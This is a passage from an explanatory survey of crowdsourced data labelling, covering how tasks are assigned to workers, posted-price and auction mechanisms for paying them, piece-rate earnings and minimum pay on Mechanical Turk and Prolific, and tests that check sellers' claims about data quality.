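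Suppose a worker is right 75% of the time. The leading answers on four photographs have probabilities of 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%. If she confirms them, the probabilities rise to 75%, 82%, 88% and 92%. The largest gains are on the first two photographs, so if she is to label two, she should get those. (QASCA actually predicts her answers by a weighted random draw, since she may not confirm the leading ones.)

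The worker's accuracy matters as well as the item's uncertainty. If this worker disagrees with the 80% answer, that answer's probability falls to 57% and it is still the most likely. If a worker who is right 90% of the time disagrees, the probability falls to 31% and the answer is no longer the most likely. The more accurate worker's label could therefore correct a mistake that the less accurate worker's label could not.

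Zheng and colleagues compared QASCA with five other methods in five jobs on Mechanical Turk. Each page paid 12 cents and contained 24 questions, four chosen by each method, so all six methods used the same workers. Each method collected an average of three labels per question, at a cost of $15 in four of the jobs and $30 in the product job, which had twice as many questions. Two jobs measured quality by accuracy, and the other three used an F-score.

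| Job | Random choice | Best rival | QASCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which film came out earlier? | 86.4% | 90.2% | 98.3% |
| Is the tweet positive, neutral or negative? | 72.2% | 73.8% | 84.6% |
| Do two listings describe the same product? | 71.1% | 73.8% | 86.0% |
| Find positive tweets about Apple | 80.9% | 83.9% | 95.7% |
| Find negative tweets about Apple | 74.7% | 76.0% | 86.7% |

QASCA beat the best rival by 8 to 12 points. The methods performed about equally at first, and QASCA's lead grew as it collected more evidence about the workers. One rival also estimated the benefit of another label but ignored who would give it, and it beat random choice by at most about 3 points. Knowing the worker therefore seems to matter a lot, but QASCA also chose items to suit the measure used for each job, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The gains are large and required no extra labels,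 so the experiment would be worth repeating with more than the 97 to 193 workers who did each job.

### Routing on working platforms

Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025), in *Minority Reports*, tested the opposite approach, cancelling planned labels that were likely to be wasted because they would disagree with the eventual majority. They used a professional labelling platform's records for two computer vision datasets, covering 196,446 and 16,000 tasks. The platform had randomly assigned several workers to each task. They predicted disagreement from the ambiguity of the image, the worker's record and how long the worker had been active in the shift. In simulations on these records, cancelling the assignments most likely to produce disagreement removed over 35% of the repeat labels and kept more than 99.9% of the majority answers.

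That is a large saving, but the majority isn't always right. If one worker spots a crossbreed that everyone else calls a poodle, this measure counts her label as waste.

Other platforms route work between people and AI models. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) describes a short-video platform where a model labels each item first. The platform accepts the label if the model is highly confident and otherwise asks a person. If the two disagree, a second person decides, because a second model would tend to give the same label as the first. *CrowdAgent* (2025) describes a system that asks workers on NetEase's Youling crowdsourcing platform to label an item when its automated labelling hasn't settled on a label. People labelled 5% or 15% of the items, depending on the task, and the system beat the alternatives that used the same share of human labels.

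### What it costs to rely on the best workers

A few workers tend to do much of the work even when nobody selects who does it. In Ho and Vaughan's experiment, 53 of the 612 workers did just over half of the job, partly because they were offered bonuses for coming back. Selecting workers concentrates the work among even fewer people.

When a few people do most of the labelling, their habits become part of the data. If one worker labels a fifth of the photographs and calls every curly-haired dog a poodle, a model trained on them may learn to do the same. A larger crowd would make more varied mistakes, some of which would cancel out.

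When a task asks for opinions, a test can remove workers who are paying full attention. Suppose a test has 20 comments to mark as offensive or not, and the answer key follows the majority view. On five of the comments, a minority of the crowd sincerely disagrees. If the pass mark is 16, careful members of that minority score 15 and fail. The remaining workers will agree with one another more, which looks like better quality but is partly the result of removing people who disagreed.

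AI developers have chosen workers in different ways. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) contrasts two 2022 projects that used people's judgements to train chatbots. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI filtered workers by agreement. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and did not filter by agreement, though they banned a few people whose work was very poor. Filtering by agreement makes sense when the requester has a definite standard for workers to apply, but it is harder to justify when the aim is to find out what people think.

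Selecting workers by their record is especially hard on newcomers, who can build a record only by working. Even without a formal ban, a system like the one Liao and colleagues tested may take away nearly all of a low-scoring worker's tasks, leaving that worker few chances to show improvement. Requesters lose too, because they eventually need new workers to replace regular ones who leave.

Reserving some work for newcomers can lower accuracy only slightly. If regular workers are 90% accurate and newcomers 70%, giving newcomers a tenth of the labels lowers average accuracy by two points. In their experiment, Ho and Vaughan gave every new worker each type of task once, even after the learning phase had ended. Prolific's limit on invitations also leaves more work for newcomers, but it can restrict the most practised workers.

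## How is a fixed price per task chosen, and what does it pay?

With a posted price, the requester makes every eligible worker the same offer before knowing what any of them would accept. Few workers take the tasks if the price is too low, and the money runs out early if it is too high.

Suppose 1,000 workers will see a job, and each will do at most one task. The requester has $50 to spend, excluding the platform's fee. Of the workers, 40% would accept a task for 5 cents, 60% for 8 cents and 70% for 10 cents.

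| Price | Workers willing | Tasks $50 can buy | Tasks done | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 400 | 1,000 | 400 | $20 |
| 8 cents | 600 | 625 | 600 | $48 |
| 10 cents | 700 | 500 | 500 | $50 |

The best of these prices is 8 cents. At 5 cents, the requester still has $30 when there are no more workers, and at 10 cents the budget runs out after about 714 workers have come by.

The number of tasks done at price p is the smaller of N × F(p) and B/p, where N is the number of workers, F(p) is the share who accept that price and B is the budget. N × F(p) rises with the price and B/p falls, so the best price is where they are equal. If acceptance rises evenly between 8 and 10 cents, the best price is about 8.2 cents, at which 610 tasks use up the $50 budget.

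A single price pays some people more than they would have settled for. *Truthful Incentives in Crowdsourcing Tasks using Regret Minimization Mechanisms* (Singla and Krause, 2013) cites proofs that paying every worker the exact minimum they would accept buys at most twice as many tasks as the best single price on the same budget. Requesters can try to recover some of the difference by holding an auction in which workers submit bids. But *Bayesian Budget Feasibility with Posted Pricing* (2015) proves that posted prices can match the best auction if every task is worth the same to the requester however many others get done. The proof assumes that the requester knows how workers' costs are distributed and only has to keep to the budget on average.

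### Learning the price while spending the budget

A real requester doesn't know the acceptance rates. Singla and Krause's method, BP-UCB, estimates them by trying different prices on the workers who turn up. It adapts a standard solution to the "multi-armed bandit" problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines without wasting too many coins on the others.

1. List some prices, each a fixed percentage above the one before. Singla and Krause used steps of 20%.
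2. For each price, take the share of workers who have accepted it so far and add an allowance for uncertainty, √(2 ln t / n). Here t is the number of workers seen so far and n is how many of them got this price.
3. Cap the result at B/(N × p), the largest share of all workers that the budget could pay at that price.
4. Offer the next worker the price with the highest score, or the lowest such price if there is a tie. Record whether the worker accepts, and repeat.

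In the example, the caps are 100% for 5 cents, 62.5% for 8 cents and 50% for 10 cents. An untried price has an unlimited allowance, so at first only the caps matter and the method offers 5 cents. After about 210 workers, the score for 5 cents drops below 62.5% and the method moves to 8 cents, occasionally offering 5 cents again to check. It never tries 10 cents, because the budget couldn't pay enough workers at that price. If workers accept at exactly their average rates, the requester gets about 545 tasks, compared with 600 for someone who knew the best price from the start.

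On a job this small, a simple pilot would do better. Offering each of the three prices to 100 workers, then 8 cents to the remaining 700, yields about 590 tasks. BP-UCB's advantage is its guarantee for large jobs. Singla and Krause define regret as how many fewer tasks a method gets done than the best fixed price would. They prove that BP-UCB's expected regret per dollar of budget shrinks towards zero as the budget grows, provided the price steps also get finer. A pilot of fixed size has no such guarantee, since it can settle on the wrong price and keep it for the rest of the job, however large the job is.

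To test BP-UCB with realistic costs, Singla and Krause surveyed 1,200 people on Mechanical Turk. They asked what monthly payment each would want for showing banner adverts on their social network page, an imaginary scheme that 72% were willing to join. They kept the bids between $10 and $100, divided them by 100, and drew from them at random to simulate pools of at least 10,000 workers. BP-UCB bought over 180% more tasks than a posted-price method from 2012. The older method was a weak comparison, though, because its recommended settings did not work in practice and Singla and Krause had to tune it by hand. Always offering the average bid also did badly. A few very large bids had raised the average in the survey to $71, while the median was $25.

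Nobody in this test accepted or refused a real offer, so it can't show how people react to a price that keeps changing. The theory assumes that each worker gets one offer and never comes back. Such a worker has no reason to refuse a price that covers their cost, but one who expects to return might refuse it and wait for a higher one. In a field experiment on wage cuts, Chen and Horton, in *Are Online Labor Markets Spot Markets for Tasks?*, found that workers quickly came to expect their current wage and quit when it was cut, unless the employer gave a reasonable justification.

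Platforms may not let requesters experiment with prices. On Prolific, a requester can't freely change the reward once a study is live. To offer more, the requester has to stop the study and publish a copy at the new price, so finding a suitable price means running a series of small studies. Prolific shows requesters how their reward compares with the rewards their target group usually sees, which gives them a starting point.

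### How low can the price go?

A person's reservation wage is the lowest wage they will accept. In *The Labor Economics of Paid Crowdsourcing* (2010), John Horton and Lydia Chilton estimated it for workers on Mechanical Turk by varying the pay and difficulty of tasks and observing when people stopped. The median was $1.38 an hour. Their model predicted that people would do less work when the pay fell or the tasks took longer, but only lower pay had that effect. The figure is therefore a rough estimate for one group of workers, and the least they would accept is a poor guide to what the work is worth. In *Performative economics, or how my paper is used in wage negotiations*, Horton later described his discomfort at the paper's influence and called the problem ultimately his own fault.

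A requester also needs to know how many workers a lower price would drive away. *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2018) measures this as an elasticity, the percentage change in labour supply for each 1% change in pay. It estimates an elasticity of around 0.1 for Mechanical Turk, so a requester who cut pay by 10% would lose only about 1% of the labour supply.

Dube and colleagues drew part of their evidence from records of about 645,000 batches of tasks posted between 2014 and 2017. They measured how readily workers accepted a batch by how long it took to disappear, adjusting for the tasks' description, size and time limit. Batches that paid 10% more disappeared only about 0.8% sooner. Because tasks can differ in ways the records don't show, they also reanalysed five experiments in which researchers had set the pay at random.

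In one of these experiments, 1,800 workers who had agreed to hear about future work were split into three groups of 600, and each group could see only its own offer. The task was to classify a product review as positive or negative, and 357 workers accepted at 3 cents, 351 at 4 cents and 371 at 5 cents. In another experiment, the task was to think of uses for a brick, and 68 of 131 people accepted it for no pay, while 82 of 118 accepted it for 25 cents. These people had already shown some interest in further work, which may have made them less sensitive to pay, but estimates of that sensitivity from ordinary task listings were just as low.

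With an elasticity of 0.1 in the opening example, if 600 workers accept 8 cents, about 572 would accept 5 cents. The higher price still gets the most tasks done, but the extra 28 tasks add about $19 to the requester's bill, or roughly 70 cents each. Most requesters would rather keep the money or leave the job open longer.

This gives requesters monopsony power, a buyer's power to hold down the price it pays. If a finished task is worth v to the requester and the elasticity is ε, the most profitable wage is v × ε/(1 + ε). For an elasticity of 0.1, that is 9% of the task's value. Dube and colleagues used a fuller model that also covers whether workers continue after a first task. They calculated that workers would receive less than 20% of what they produce if requesters used their power fully.

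It is less certain whether requesters do so. *Monopsony and Employer Mis-optimization Explain Why Wages Bunch at Round Numbers* (Dube, Manning and Naidu, 2019) shows that pay clusters at round numbers, including in online labour markets, and attributes this mainly to employers not fine-tuning their wages. It also finds that the more power employers have, the less carelessness is needed to explain the clustering, so round prices are compatible with requesters keeping most of the value.

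Requesters have a surprising amount of power, given that the marketplace is open and has thousands of them. An earlier study found that 10% of requesters posted over 98% of the tasks, but Dube and colleagues put more weight on the difficulty of comparing tasks. Workers differ in which tasks they like, and on Mechanical Turk they couldn't sort tasks by hourly pay.

More recent evidence from Prolific supports the idea that workers respond to pay when they can see it. Adamo and Cantarella (2026), in *Work that Counts, and Work that Doesn't*, studied British workers on the platform between December 2024 and May 2025. In an experiment, workers searched grids for a particular emoji, with the pay per grid always shown on screen. An unexpected 10% change in that pay changed the time they spent by about 11%. In their ordinary working week, the same kind of change altered their hours by only 3% to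 4%, and those who couldn't accurately recall their earnings responded least.

The pay workers expected had a larger effect on their ordinary week, with an elasticity of 0.8 to 1.0. The two studies show the opposite of the pattern one would normally expect, since workers can leave one requester for another more easily than they can leave a platform. The platforms, years and measures all differ, so the estimates can't be compared directly. But cutting pay may not be as safe for a requester on Prolific as it was on Mechanical Turk.

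### What piece rates come to per hour

A task that pays 6 cents and takes 30 seconds appears to pay $7.20 an hour, since a worker can finish 120 in that time. But a worker who spends a quarter of the hour looking for work finishes only 90 and earns $5.40. The requester would have to pay 8 cents per task to bring that back up to $7.20.

A piece rate of r per task pays an hourly wage of 3,600 × r / (s + u), where s is the seconds of paid work per task and u is the associated unpaid seconds. A requester can measure s with a short trial but can't see u, because workers spend most of that time outside the requester's tasks.

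*A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2018) measured hourly earnings with a browser plugin that 2,676 workers had chosen to install. The plugin recorded when they accepted each task and when they submitted or returned it. The median worker earned $1.77 an hour, and the mean was $3.13. Only 4% earned more than $7.25 an hour, the US federal minimum wage.

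Some workers accepted several tasks at once to reserve them, so part of the recorded time was spent waiting. When Hara and colleagues counted overlapping time only once, the median hourly wage rose to $2.11. Including gaps of up to a minute between tasks lowered it to $1.99. All of these methods give a result close to $2, though people who install a tool to track their wages may not be typical workers.

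Workers spent the most unpaid time on tasks they started and then returned, at 28 minutes for every hour on tasks they submitted. That may be an overestimate, because some tasks probably sat open while the worker did something else. The median returned task took 28 seconds, but the mean was over six minutes. Gaps between tasks totalled only 4,603 hours, against 98,202 hours on submitted work, but this excludes searches longer than the one-minute limit. Rejections mattered less, at 0.6% of the tasks whose outcome the plugin recorded, though workers may have kept that figure low by returning risky tasks unpaid.

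Unpaid time doesn't explain all of the low pay. The average requester paid $11.58 an hour for completed work, but low-paying requesters posted far more tasks. Pay also varied widely by type of work, with a median of $1.13 an hour for transcribing text from images and $10.30 for evaluating videos. Tasks with higher rewards tended to pay more per hour, with the trend line rising from $2.06 for a 1-cent task to $8.84 for a $1 task. But reward explained only 18% of the variation in hourly pay, so workers could learn little from the listed price about how well a particular task paid.

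Pay on Prolific looks much better or only slightly better, depending on which hours are counted. *Promoting Participant wellbeing and engagement*, published by the company, reports that average pay over the previous six months was above the £9 ($12) an hour it recommends. That rate covers only time spent inside studies. Adamo and Cantarella checked the earnings of 1,377 workers against platform records. On average, these workers made £22.01 in a week and reported 9.45 hours of work, or £2.33 an hour. People are bad at estimating their hours, a few gave very high numbers, and the total may include searching and waiting. When asked to imagine a session with no breaks or waiting, the same workers expected to earn £16.50 in two and a quarter hours, or £7.33 an hour. Time spent waiting for studies probably explains much of the difference. Most of the workers had other sources of income, and 79%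 had a job outside the platform.

### Minimum pay

Crowd workers are legally contractors, so minimum-wage laws don't protect them (Turkopticon, *Fair payment*), and if a piece rate has a minimum, the platform usually sets it. Prolific's minimum was £5 ($6.50) an hour from 2014 until April 2022, when the company raised it to £6 ($8), citing the cost of living (Haycraft Mee, 2022). It has not changed since.

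Prolific calculates the hourly rate from the median time that workers actually took, to stop requesters from evading the hourly minimum by claiming that a long task is short. In one of its examples, a study pays £3 for an estimated 20 minutes, or £9 an hour. If the median is 35 minutes, the rate is only £5.14 an hour, and the requester has to add 50p for each person to reach the minimum.

Basing the minimum rate on the median completion time protects typical workers better than slow ones. Rewards are fixed, so when a study pays exactly $8 an hour at the median, someone who takes 50% longer earns $5.33 an hour. Time spent searching for studies is also unpaid. If it takes up a quarter of the hour, a worker on the $8 minimum earns $6 for that hour. People who return a study or run out of time get nothing, while those found ineligible after starting must receive at least 14 cents.

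For the requester in the opening example, if each task takes 30 seconds, an hourly minimum of $8 rules out the 5-cent price but allows 8 cents, which was already the best price. Paying the recommended $12 an hour means 10 cents a task, so the same $50 buys 500 tasks instead of 600. Economic theory suggests that a moderate minimum does less harm to employment when buyers have monopsony power, because it attracts workers whom the lower wage had put off. With an elasticity of 0.1, it would attract few such workers, and the main effect would be to move money from requesters to workers, unless requesters bought less.

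A guaranteed minimum rate can also attract more people than there is work for. Fairwork, an Oxford-based project that rates platforms on working conditions, credited Prolific in 2022 with using measures such as waiting lists to keep enough work available for its members. Combining the minimum rate with a waiting list mostly benefits people already on the platform.

Low pay also changes who takes part. In *Unlocking Insights into Prolific*, Aksoy and Nevo (2025) report an experiment on the platform in which the lowest wage workers would accept was strongly correlated with their economic circumstances and preferences, so a badly paid study attracts an unrepresentative group. Drawing on this research, Prolific suggests paying about $12.50 an hour for studies of up to 15 minutes and $16 for those of 30 minutes, well above its minimum. An unrepresentative sample matters most when a requester is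 collecting opinions, such as ratings of chatbot replies, because the missing people may have answered differently.

Prolific also cites a 2023 experiment in which higher pay reduced drop-out and improved data quality on both Prolific and Mechanical Turk, while extra instructions and warnings had no measurable effect. Neither study tested a minimum-pay rule itself. Such a test would have to compare the same kinds of work before and after a change such as the 2022 increase, and count the studies that requesters decided not to post.

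## Can an auction find the right price?

In a reverse auction, workers name their prices, so the requester has less to guess than with a posted price. But this gives workers a reason to ask for more than they would accept.

Suppose a requester has 100 cents and five workers could each do one task. Fay would accept as little as 10 cents, Gus 15, Hal 20, Ivy 30 and Jo 50. If everyone bids these amounts and the requester pays winners what they bid, four tasks cost 75 cents. But if Fay, Gus and Hal guess that Ivy will ask for 30 cents, each of them can bid 29 and still win. Their three tasks then cost 87 cents, and the requester can't afford Ivy.

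Inflated bids don't necessarily ruin an auction. *Compensation Design* (2026) cites work by Bhawalkar, Dean and colleagues (2025) on auctions that pay winners their own bids under a budget. They proved that in a large market the buyer still gets at least a fixed fraction of the best possible outcome. The proof applies to bidders in equilibrium, where nobody could do better by changing their own bid. Workers who have never seen anyone else's bids may be far from equilibrium.

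### Removing the reason to bid high

The standard remedy goes back to the economist William Vickrey in 1961. A worker's bid determines only whether she wins, and other people's bids determine how much she earns. If the requester has a single task, Fay wins with her bid of 10 cents and gets 15, Gus's bid. Bidding 14 would still earn her 15 cents, and bidding 16 would lose her the task. Gus could win by bidding 9, but he would get only 10 cents, Fay's bid, for work he wouldn't do for less than 15. Nobody gains by misstating their cost, so economists call the rule truthful, or incentive compatible.

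Extending the auction to several tasks by paying every winner the lowest losing bid can exceed the requester's budget. If the requester has 100 cents and hires Fay, Gus, Hal and Ivy, each of them gets 50 cents, Jo's losing bid. The total is 200 cents, even though the four would have accepted 75 cents between them.

Singer (2010), in *Budget Feasible Mechanisms*, set out to design truthful rules whose total payments never exceed the budget. When all tasks are worth the same, his rule works as follows:

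1. Sort the bids from lowest to highest.
2. Find the largest number of workers, k, for which the k-th lowest bid is no more than B/k, where B is the budget.
3. Hire those k workers. Pay each of them B/k or the next bid, whichever is smaller.

| Workers hired | Highest bid among them | Equal share of 100 cents | Is the bid within the share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | Yes |
| 2 | 15 | 50 | Yes |
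| 3 | 20 | 33.3 | Yes |
| 4 | 30 | 25 | No |
| 5 | 50 | 20 | No |

The requester hires Fay, Gus and Hal. An equal share would be 33.3 cents, but Ivy's bid is lower, so each of the three gets 30 cents and the total is 90. A buyer who knew all the costs could have bought four tasks.

Fay gets 30 cents whether she bids 10 or 29, and if she bids 31 she loses her place to Ivy. Ivy could get hired by bidding 25, but she would earn only 25 cents for work that costs her 30.

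The payment has to be capped at the next bid, or workers could profit by bidding below their cost. Suppose Hal's cost were 28 cents and each winner received the full 33.3. Ivy, whose cost is 30 cents, could then bid 27, take Hal's place and make a profit of 3.3 cents. With the cap, she would get only 28 cents and lose 2.

*Mechanism Design for Crowdsourcing*, by Anari, Goel and Nikzad, describes another way to picture the rule, as a falling price. The requester starts high and lowers the price until the budget can pay everyone who is still willing. At 50 cents, all five workers are willing, and paying them would cost 250 cents. At 30 cents, four are willing, and paying them would cost 120 cents. Just below 30 cents, Ivy drops out, and the requester can afford the other three.

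A posted price of 20 cents would have bought the same three tasks for only 60 cents, but the requester would have had to know Hal's cost to set that price. The rule is designed to get as many tasks as possible from the budget, not to save money.

### How much does honesty cost the buyer?

Singer proved that his rule always gets at least half as many tasks done as a buyer who knows every cost, and that no truthful rule within the budget can guarantee more.

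A truthful auction, in which workers gain nothing by misstating their costs, can hire fewer people than a buyer who already knows those costs. Suppose Kit and Lee each need at least 51 cents to do a task and the budget is 100 cents. A rule that guarantees any share of the best possible result has to hire one of them, say Kit. Now suppose Kit's real cost is 10 cents. She could still bid 51, win and get at least 51, so a truthful rule has to pay her at least that much when she bids 10. That leaves at most 49 cents, which is too little for Lee. A buyer who knew the costs could have hired both for 61 cents.

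Labelling jobs usually involve many workers who each cost a tiny part of the budget. For such markets, Anari and colleagues designed a rule that guarantees about 63% of the best possible value, and proved that no truthful rule can do better. Under this rule, the platform buys a smaller share of a worker's time the more pay she asks for. The guarantee is still about 59% in a smaller market where all workers are equally valuable and the most expensive one costs a twentieth of the budget.

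An auction also needs competition. If a dataset is worthless without a speaker of a particular language, and only one is available, a truthful auction that is certain to hire her must pay her the whole budget. Singer illustrates this with a corkscrew and several bottles of wine.

### Pricing workers as they arrive

Singer's original rule needs all the bids at once, but crowd workers arrive one at a time and are unlikely to wait hours for a decision. *Pricing Mechanisms for Crowdsourcing Markets* (Singer and Mittal, 2013) adapts the rule to answer each worker immediately. Each worker states her price per task and the most tasks she would do, and earlier workers' bids determine what she is offered.

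Suppose a requester has a budget of $80 and expects 800 workers. The requester reserves $40 for the last 400 workers, $20 for the 200 before them, $10 for the 100 before those, and so on. After 400 bids, the requester works out which of them would have won under a budget of $40 and sets the new price at the highest of those winning bids. (For the five bids in the earlier example, with a budget of 100 cents, the price would be Hal's 20 cents.) Later workers who bid no more than this price get the full price for each task until the $40 runs out, and those who bid more get no work.

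To a worker, this amounts to a posted price that she can't see until she has bid. The requester benefits because an honest bid shows how much the worker wants, whereas her refusal of a posted price of 8 cents would show only that she wants more than 8.

The full method also allows for a worker who could do most of the job alone. At each stage, with probability two-thirds, the requester offers that stage's entire budget to a single worker who bids low enough and wants enough tasks. This step protects the theoretical guarantee in extreme cases, but a requester who wants labels from several people would probably not want to use it.

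Singer and Mittal also designed a version for requesters who need a fixed number of tasks done, such as labelling all 10,000 dog photographs. It uses the first half of the bids to estimate the minimum cost of twice as many tasks, then sets a price using that amount as the budget. The theory assumes that workers are together willing to do at least 100 times as many tasks as the requester needs. Even then, the requester can't always pay close to the lowest possible cost. If one worker would do everything for a cent and everyone else wants a dollar, a truthful rule that gets the whole job done has to pay that worker at least a dollar.

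### What happened when workers could bid

Singer and Mittal tested bidding on Mechanical Turk through their own service, Mechanical Perk. They posted an ordinary task in which workers entered their bids, then paid the winners through Amazon's bonus system. Each assignment showed six pie charts, and the worker had to estimate the percentage of each that was red.

In the first experiment, 391 workers each bid once. They could ask for up to 40 cents per task and request up to 25 tasks. On average, they asked for 16.33 cents per task and requested 16 tasks. The researchers then shuffled these bids into random orders and simulated jobs with budgets from $50 to $1,000.

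After 16 to 32 bids, the price typically varied by only 1 to 2 cents. In the simulations, the method bought about half as many tasks as a buyer who knew every cost would have, and almost as many as Singer's original rule would have with all the bids available.

The theorem guarantees far less, only 1/360 of what the all-knowing buyer would get, or 1/120 if the requester saves the whole budget for the second half of the workers. If that buyer could get 3,600 tasks done, the theorem would guarantee 10, while the simulations suggest around 1,800. The guarantee is so low because the proof has to cover unlucky arrival orders and workers who could do much of the job alone, and it multiplies the losses it allows for each. Singer and Mittal mainly wanted to show that the guarantee doesn't get worse as the number of workers or tasks grows.

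The simulations may be somewhat optimistic because they treat workers' bids as their true costs. If workers bid above their true costs, a buyer who knew those costs could have bought more tasks, and the method's share of that total would be below half.

The second experiment let workers bid up to 15 times, for up to five tasks each time. They received 3 cents for every round, whether or not they won. The researchers paid winners what they had bid and didn't explain how the system chose them.

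| Group | Winning bids | Workers at round four |
|---|---|---|
| Always win | All, until the worker's total reached $3 | 16 |
| Fixed secret price | Up to 4 cents | 16 |
| Random secret price | Up to a price that changed each time | 11 |
| Always lose | None | 10 |

Average bids rose in the group where the system accepted every bid, and fell in the groups where it rejected bids at random or every time. Singer and Mittal took this as clear evidence that workers bid strategically. People who earn whatever they ask for would be expected to ask for more, but the fall is harder to interpret, because the average would also drop if the highest bidders gave up first.

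Rejection seems to have driven workers away. Almost nobody in the "always lose" and "random secret price" groups stayed beyond six rounds, even though they were paid 3 cents for each bid. The numbers are small, though, with about 310 workers across the four groups, and most people in every group left early.

Bidding did not harm the quality of the work. The 161 workers who won tasks under the auction rule were off by an average of 2.57 percentage points, compared with 2.59 for 66 workers who received a fixed 3 cents per task. Among the 271 workers who won tasks under any of the bidding schemes, a worker's bid was not significantly linked to her accuracy.

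Neither experiment compared workers' bids with their true costs. The results show that workers react to how they are treated in an auction, but not that they bid honestly when that is their best strategy. A worker who doesn't understand the payment rule, or doesn't trust the requester to follow it, may still ask for more than their true cost.

### Buying accuracy as well as quantity

An auction based only on price favours careless workers. Someone who clicks at random makes almost no effort, so she can underbid everyone who looks at the photographs they label. Singer and Mittal assumed that the requester could check whether work met a minimum standard, and that all work above that standard was equally useful. Other auctions take workers' accuracy into account when choosing among bids.

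*A Budget-Limited Mechanism for Category-Aware Crowdsourcing Systems* (Luo and Jennings, 2020) presents INCARE, an auction for questions with two possible answers. Workers bid a separate price for each task they are willing to do. The requester keeps estimates of how likely each answer is to be correct and how accurate each worker is in each category, since a basketball fan may know little about cars.

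1. For each bid, estimate how much the worker's answer would reduce uncertainty about the task, and divide this by her price.
2. Take the bid with the highest result. Accept it if its price fits within a share of the budget that depends on how much it contributes.
3. Collect the answer, then update the probability of each answer and the estimates of workers' accuracy.
4. Repeat until no acceptable bids remain.
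5. Pay each winner the highest price she could have asked and still won.

INCARE measures uncertainty by entropy, −θ ln θ − (1 − θ) ln(1 − θ), where θ is the probability that the answer is "yes". Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely for a question about cars, so its entropy is 0.693. An answer from a worker who is right 90% of the time on cars would reduce the entropy to 0.325, while an answer from one who is right 70% of the time would reduce it only to 0.611. The better worker's answer removes about 4.5 times as much uncertainty, so if the other worker asks for 4 cents, the better worker can ask for almost 18 cents and still rank higher.

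Luo and Jennings tested INCARE on real answers from 126 workers to 360 questions about food, basketball, cars and countries. It was up to 40% more accurate than DOCS, which also matches workers to categories but doesn't collect their prices. Compared with two methods that gave each worker a single skill level, INCARE was at least 75% more accurate on the smallest budget and at least 15% more accurate on the largest.

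The workers in this test didn't bid. Luo and Jennings assumed that a worker's cost rose in line with her accuracy, and that DOCS offered everyone the average cost. Under these assumptions the best workers would refuse to work for DOCS, which gave INCARE a large built-in advantage. Luo and Jennings report broadly similar results with other cost formulas. But Singer and Mittal found no significant link between bids and accuracy in their pie-chart experiment, so better workers may not always charge more.

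INCARE's payments could also be hard to calculate in a live job. To find the most a winner could have asked for and still won, the requester has to rerun the selection without her bid. The rerun may select workers whose answers the requester never bought, and the later selections depend on those answers.

A requester can fix the accuracy it needs and look for the cheapest way to reach it, instead of getting the most accuracy from a budget. *Truthful Interval Cover Mechanisms for Crowdsourcing Applications* (Dayama, Narayanaswamy and colleagues, 2015) does this for tasks that come in a natural order. For example, commuters could bid to measure traffic or air quality along the part of a road they already travel. The auction looks for a cheap set of bids that gives every point on the road enough coverage.

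Their condition for enough coverage, when workers differ in accuracy, is that the sum of (2p − 1) over the workers on a task must be at least 8 ln(1/ε), where p is a worker's accuracy, which must be at least two-thirds, and ε is the acceptable error rate. For a 5% error rate, this requires 40 workers with 80% accuracy, although a majority vote among seven such workers would be enough if their errors were independent. An auction can therefore find low prices but still waste money by buying far more labels than the task needs.

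This approach also requires the requester to know how accurate each worker is. In *Mechanism Design for Cost Optimal PAC Learning*, Garg, Bhattacharya and colleagues propose an auction in which labellers report their own error rates, with payments that make honest reporting their best choice. They assume labellers know these rates, and give the example of agencies that have worked with the same editors for years. A casual worker who has never labelled dog breeds probably doesn't know how often she will be wrong, so even an honest report may be of little use.

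### Paying for information

*Buying Data of Unknown Quality* (Hu, Wainwright and Bates, 2026) treats buying data as buying a quantity of information. A buyer wants to estimate something, such as how often a model agrees with people, and sellers offer samples that differ in cost and noise. The buyer needs more samples when they are noisier.

Each seller's data has a variance V, and n samples give an error of V/n. The buyer wants to keep β × V/n plus the total payment as low as possible, where the accuracy weight β says how much a smaller error is worth. If the buyer knows every seller's variance, the auction runs as follows:

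1. Each seller bids a price per sample, p.
2. The buyer multiplies each price by the seller's variance to get a score. The lowest score wins.
3. The winner's price per sample is the runner-up's score divided by the winner's variance.
4. The buyer takes √β × V/√s samples, where V is the winner's variance and s is the runner-up's score.

Suppose Asha's samples cost her $2 each and have a variance of 1, while Bram's cost him $1 each and have a variance of 4. The accuracy weight is 400. If both bid their costs, Asha's score is 2 × 1 = 2 and Bram's is 1 × 4 = 4. Asha's lower score wins even though she bids twice as much per sample, because the buyer would need four of Bram's samples to learn as much as from one of hers. She gets 4/1 = $4 per sample and sells 20 × 1/√4 = 10 samples.

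The buyer pays $40 for an error of 1/10. Buying 40 samples from Bram at cost would have given the same error for the same money. Asha makes a $20 profit because she is the better seller. If she bid $3 instead of $2, she would still win and be paid the same amount, so she has no reason to inflate her price.

### Checking exaggerated claims

When the buyer has to ask sellers about their quality, Asha has a reason to lie. If she claims a variance of 0.5, the auction treats each sample as twice as informative, so the buyer pays twice as much for each and orders half as many.

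| Asha's claimed variance | Price per sample | Samples sold | Payment | Asha's profit | Buyer's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (true) | $4 | 10 | $40 | $20 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | $8 | 5 | $40 | $30 | 0.20 |

Hu and colleagues therefore add a test after delivery. The buyer estimates the variance from the samples and pays nothing if it is higher than the seller claimed. Asha still bears the cost of producing the data.

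Honest sellers can also fail a strict test, because with a large sample the estimate comes out above the true variance about half the time by chance. If Asha told the truth and had a 50% chance of failing, her expected payment would be $20, which would only cover her $20 cost. A seller with a smaller lead over the runner-up would lose money on average and probably not take part.

A more lenient test subtracts a safety margin from the estimate, so that an honest seller fails only about 5% of the time. Asha's expected profit would then be about $18. The margin shrinks as the sample grows. For normally distributed data, it is about 7% of the variance with 1,000 samples, small enough to catch a seller who claims half her true variance. With only ten samples, the margin is so wide that the same false claim would usually pass.

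Hu and colleagues proved that as the purchase grows, sellers can do almost as well as possible by reporting almost honestly. They then simulated ten sellers using CIFAR-10H, a set of images that many people have labelled. Each seller had to report how many independent labels it provided per image, which is hard to verify because a seller might reuse labels or hire people who copy one another.

Without a test, sellers profited most by exaggerating their quality as much as possible. With either test, the most profitable claim was much closer to the truth. The strict test led sellers to understate their quality considerably, to be safe, while the lenient test led them to understate it slightly. The lenient test also kept more kinds of seller willing to take part.

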